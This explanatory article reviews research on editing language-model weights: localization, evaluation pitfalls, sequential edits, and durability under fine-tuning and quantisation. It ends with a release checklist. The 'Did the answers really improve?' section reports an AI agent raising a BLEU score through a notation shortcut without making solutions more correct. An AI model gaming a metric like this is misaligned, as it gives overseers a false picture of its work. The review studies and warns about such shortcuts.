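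Researchers also take a successful edit as evidence that they found the right place in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that this inference can fail. They used linear probes to choose 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to edit for truthfulness. Adding steering vectors at those heads improved the model's answers much more than adding them at 16 random heads, which looked like strong evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

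The researchers then used preference training to find the best rank-one change for each set of heads. With these changes, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. Five of 24 randomly picked heads were each enough on their own, though none of them had scored highly on the probes. The random heads had looked useless earlier because the steering vectors were far from the best change for those heads.

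Location may therefore matter more for edits computed by a formula than for those made by training, because only training can adjust to a poor choice of component. The safest way to choose a layer is to try edits at several layers and compare the results.

### Did the answers really improve?

An edit can also raise a model's score through a shortcut. In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to improve its BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU counts the short sequences of symbols that an answer shares with a reference answer. The agent could change up to 131,072 weights and check its edits on practice problems 50 times, though it needed only two or three checks per run.

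On hidden test problems, BLEU rose by 24–32% for second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 for equations with a polynomial on the right-hand side. The researchers also checked each solution by substituting it back into its equation, but didn't show the agent the results. The original model solved 81% of the second-order equations correctly, and the three edited models solved 76–83%. The edits had changed the notation. For instance, the reference answers wrote constants as C_{1}, with braces that the model normally left out. One run changed only the vectors of two tokens, 3,072 weights in all.

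Koltcov and colleagues also made random edits of the same size as the agent's. Some changed random neurons in the same layers, and others kept the agent's neurons but wrote in a random direction. All of them changed BLEU by less than 0.01, while the agent's edits raised it by about 0.09 to 0.13 on the same second-order problems. This shows that the agent's direction mattered, but only the substitution check could show whether a higher BLEU score meant more correct solutions. When the researchers made one edit 50% stronger, BLEU was still above its original level (0.54 compared with 0.46), but the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 40%.

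Training has the same weakness. Reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward would have rewarded this shortcut, and SFT on the reference answers would have taught the model their notation too. In either case, a developer needs a second measure that isn't used to choose the change.

The same agent did make a real improvement when it edited the model to sort Reddit comments into six emotions and a neutral class. The score was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes. Each class's F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses that label with the share of true cases it finds.

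| Version | Macro-F1, test | Macro-F1, second hidden set | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.100 | 0.175 | 8.4% |
| Edited only to give a valid label | 0.101 | – | 16.7% |
| Random directions in the same weights | 0.103 | – | 16.9% |
| Agent's edits, three runs | 0.396–0.451 | 0.455–0.476 | 39.4–45.3% |
| Ridge regression, without an AI agent | 0.424 | 0.464 | 42.0% |

The agent's edits taught the model to answer with one of the seven labels, which it originally did in only 39% of its answers, but they also used information about emotion that was already present in the model's activations. An edit that taught only the answer format left accuracy close to the 14% expected from guessing.

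In two runs, the agent fitted a linear classifier to 2,100 labelled comments and wrote it into the output vectors of the label words. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit such a classifier, did about as well once the researchers specified which vectors to change. The agent's main contribution was therefore finding where and how to intervene. Because the edit was fitted to labelled examples, it is close to training the last layer, but Koltcov and colleagues didn't compare it with fine-tuning on the same comments.

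There were other failures on the hidden tests. In a separate task, the agent tried to delete as many MLP neurons as possible without making the model worse at labelling emotions. One run deleted 55% of them. The score rose from 0.190 to 0.215 on the practice set but fell from 0.197 to 0.150 on the second hidden set. A worse problem was that, after the deletions, the model wrote a valid label in only 7% of its answers on the test set. The score did not reflect this because it depended on which label the model gave the highest probability.

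Selection explains part of this. When a developer tries many edits or training checkpoints and keeps the one that scores best on a small practice set, that score is usually partly due to luck.

### How did tests exaggerate the success of edits?

Even a hidden test can overstate how well an edit worked if it helps the model to answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama-2-7B-Chat's wrong answers, one edit at a time. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average under ordinary question-answering conditions, compared with about 96% in the tests that editing researchers usually ran. The average makes fact editing look worse than it is, because it includes two methods that store facts in added memory modules and scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. But ROME's score also fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and MEMIT's from 92.9% to 55.2%.

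Two features of the usual tests did most of the damage:

- **Teacher forcing.** The test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before asking for the next one. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert". The test replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" and carries on. If each name is one token, the model can still score two thirds.
- **Cutting the answer to the right length.** One edited model gave Röntgen's name correctly, then repeated it again and again. A test that stops after the first copy counts this as a success. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, success fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the researchers let the model decide where to stop. With task instructions in the prompt, it fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

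The tests also used the same wording as the edit and gave credit for partly correct answers. These problems also affect fine-tuning. One of the six methods, FT-M, is a form of fine-tuning, and its success on the Llama 2 questions fell from 100% to 61.1%. Under realistic conditions, it was about as reliable as ROME.

### What happens after thousands of edits?

A developer who corrects facts as the world changes has to keep editing the same model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the corrected answer to at most 0.2% of the edited questions. FT-M kept 40.5% of its corrections on average, but the three models edited with it scored only 0.4%, 7.2% and 20.4% on questions whose answers should not have changed.

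Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain why the order of work matters so much. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 single edits, yet the model could take 10,000 edits if they went in together. The difference is easiest to see with a single weight. Let kᵢ be the key for edit i, rᵢ the missing part of its output, and C₀ the protection for ordinary keys. The total change to the weight is then:

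- Σ rᵢkᵢ / (C₀ + kᵢ²) if each edit ignores the earlier ones
- Σ rᵢkᵢ / (C₀ + k₁² + … + kᵢ²) if each edit also protects the earlier keys
- (Σ rᵢkᵢ) / (C₀ + Σ kᵢ²) if one calculation covers all the edits

If every k, every r and C₀ equal 1, the three totals after 1,000 edits are 500, about 6.5 and just under 1. The first total grows in proportion to the number of edits, the second grows logarithmically, and the third never passes 1. This is a worst case, in which every edit pushes the same way by the same amount, whereas real edits partly cancel. But once the weights have grown a lot, the keys and missing outputs can grow too, and the collapse speeds up.

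The remedy is to make edits one at a time but arrive at the weights that a single calculation would have given. For a full matrix, this takes two running sums:

A = C₀ + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ

with each rᵢ measured from the original model. The total change is BA⁻¹, which is MEMIT's formula for all the edits so far, and a new edit adds just one term to each sum. The match is exact only for edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of facts:

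| Facts and number of edits | Gives the new answer | Gives it when reworded | Keeps its answers to unrelated prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| zsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| zsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

The method clearly prevents collapse, but Liu and colleagues overstate its success when they say that it maintains high performance on all their editing measures. On CounterFact, only 11.3% of unrelated prompts kept their original answers after the first 1,000 edits. These prompts are about similar subjects, such as Marseille when the edit is about Paris, so the edits seem to spread to neighbouring facts. This problem barely shows up in MMLU scores.

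Other recent methods also last longer. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with older methods lost nearly all their general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method preserved most of it through 20,877. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the methods that keep working over long sequences of edits rescale each edit's gradients using statistics from earlier edits, and that performance collapses immediately without this step. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for each fact and shows working examples after 20,000 edits. One of its sample answers correctly starts with "Massachusetts" but continues into a list of other places in New England, which a test that cut the answer short would miss.

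Forgetting can also build up over repeated fine-tuning. A developer can limit it by returning to an earlier checkpoint and training on all the data together, much as the batch calculation starts from the original weights. These studies cover only edits to facts, and none tests the effect of adding a refusal edit to a model that already has, say, an edit against loops.

### Do edits survive later training?

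Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks, mostly common-sense reasoning. They tested 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and training method. These are success rates for 1,000 edits from zsRE:

| Model and editor | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
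| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Most edits weakened, but by very different amounts. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J and removed most of those in Llama 2, so a developer can't assume a result for one model will hold for another. When an edit disappeared, the old answer didn't always return. In one case, an edit changed the model's answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the answer was London.

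AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's success by 35.4 points and MEMIT's by 9.7. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores facts in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so the training loss doesn't penalize changes to them. This may be only part of the reason, because a plain gradient step, −η e hᵀ, barely changes what a matrix does with inputs perpendicular to h. Training on ordinary text should therefore leave those directions mostly unchanged. Training may instead change the earlier layers, so that the edited matrix no longer receives the key for which the edit was written.

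After making 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers. Success on CounterFact still fell from 100% to 60.3%, so freezing the edited layers did not protect the edits. They also report that training every layer did less damage, leaving success at 90.6%. That is doubtful, because their main results give 49–57% for the same model, editor, dataset and number of edits.

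Later training can also erase what a model learned from earlier fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare edits with the same facts taught by fine-tuning, so their results don't show that edits are more fragile.

### Do edits survive quantisation?

Developers often quantise a finished model, and the rounding can remove a small change. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, compared MEMIT with fine-tuning and LoRA as ways to correct facts in Llama 3 8B. They compressed the model either before or after the correction, using two 4-bit quantisation methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and a pruning method called Wanda. Each cell gives the success rate in the better order, then in the worse order, both calculated from the errors the paper reports.

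| Compression | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 93 / 92 | 99 / 95 | 100 / 92 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84 / 81 | 79 / 43 | 58 / 21 |
| Wanda, 25% of weights removed | 95 / 71 | 99 / 96 | 95 / 87 |

Overall, edits were no more fragile than changes made by training. MEMIT held up much better than the two training methods under GPTQ, but it was the most sensitive to whether pruning came before or after editing. Correcting the facts first generally worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first generally worked better with AWQ and pruning. MMLU scores were nearly the same in either order, even where the order changed MEMIT's success by 24 points, so a general benchmark can't show whether an edit survived.

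Kolbeinsson and colleagues also combined the corrections with unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge. The order of the two steps made almost no difference when the unlearning method was RMU. When it was gradient difference, MEMIT's success was 93% in the better order and 53% in the worse one. Fine-tuning's success was 99% and 32%, respectively.

Editing a model that is already in 4-bit form can be difficult. *CACHE-UK* (2026) edited facts about finance in such a model, and existing methods succeeded on only 12–22% of test questions, while the new method succeeded on 28%. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) instead trained small gates to suppress chosen knowledge in a 16-bit model and then reduced the model to 8 bits, which lowered the main unlearning score only from 0.770 to 0.762. This is weak evidence that formula-based edits would survive rounding, because the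 gates were trained and 8-bit rounding is much milder than 4-bit.

An edit that has to last should therefore come after the final training run. If another run follows, the developer should expect to retest the edit and perhaps recalculate it, since training may have changed the activations it depends on. With quantisation, it is worth comparing an edit made beforehand with one made afterwards.

### What tests should an edited model pass before release?

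Most of these tests would suit a fine-tuned model equally well. The developer should fix the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. **Test the model that users will get.** This means the final quantised weights, the normal sampling settings and answers that run until the model stops by itself.
2. **Use new questions.** Neither the person nor the agent that made the edit should have seen them. They should include several wordings and prompt formats, because edits that work with one format can fail with another.
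3. **Check the result in a second way.** For mathematics, this could mean substituting the solution back into the equation. For a loop repair, it means counting correct answers as well as finished ones.
4. **Compare the edit with simpler explanations.** A random edit of the same size shows whether the direction matters. A changed prompt or sampling setting shows whether the model needed an edit at all, and a short training run on the same data shows whether training would have done better.
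5. **Look for damage close to the target and far from it.** A corrected fact calls for questions about similar subjects, and a refusal edit calls for harmless requests that sound dangerous. General tests need enough questions to detect a loss that matters. If two models each answer about 70% correctly on separate samples of n questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/n). With 4,200 questions this is one percentage point, so a two-point loss would only just stand out. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed.
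6. **Repeat the safety tests.** Edits can weaken the safeguards of open-weight models, so anyone who builds on an edited model should test its safety again.
7. **Retest every earlier edit.** The developer should do this after each new edit, training run or change of number format, and keep the original weights and a record of each edit so that it is possible to remove one or recalculate them all together.
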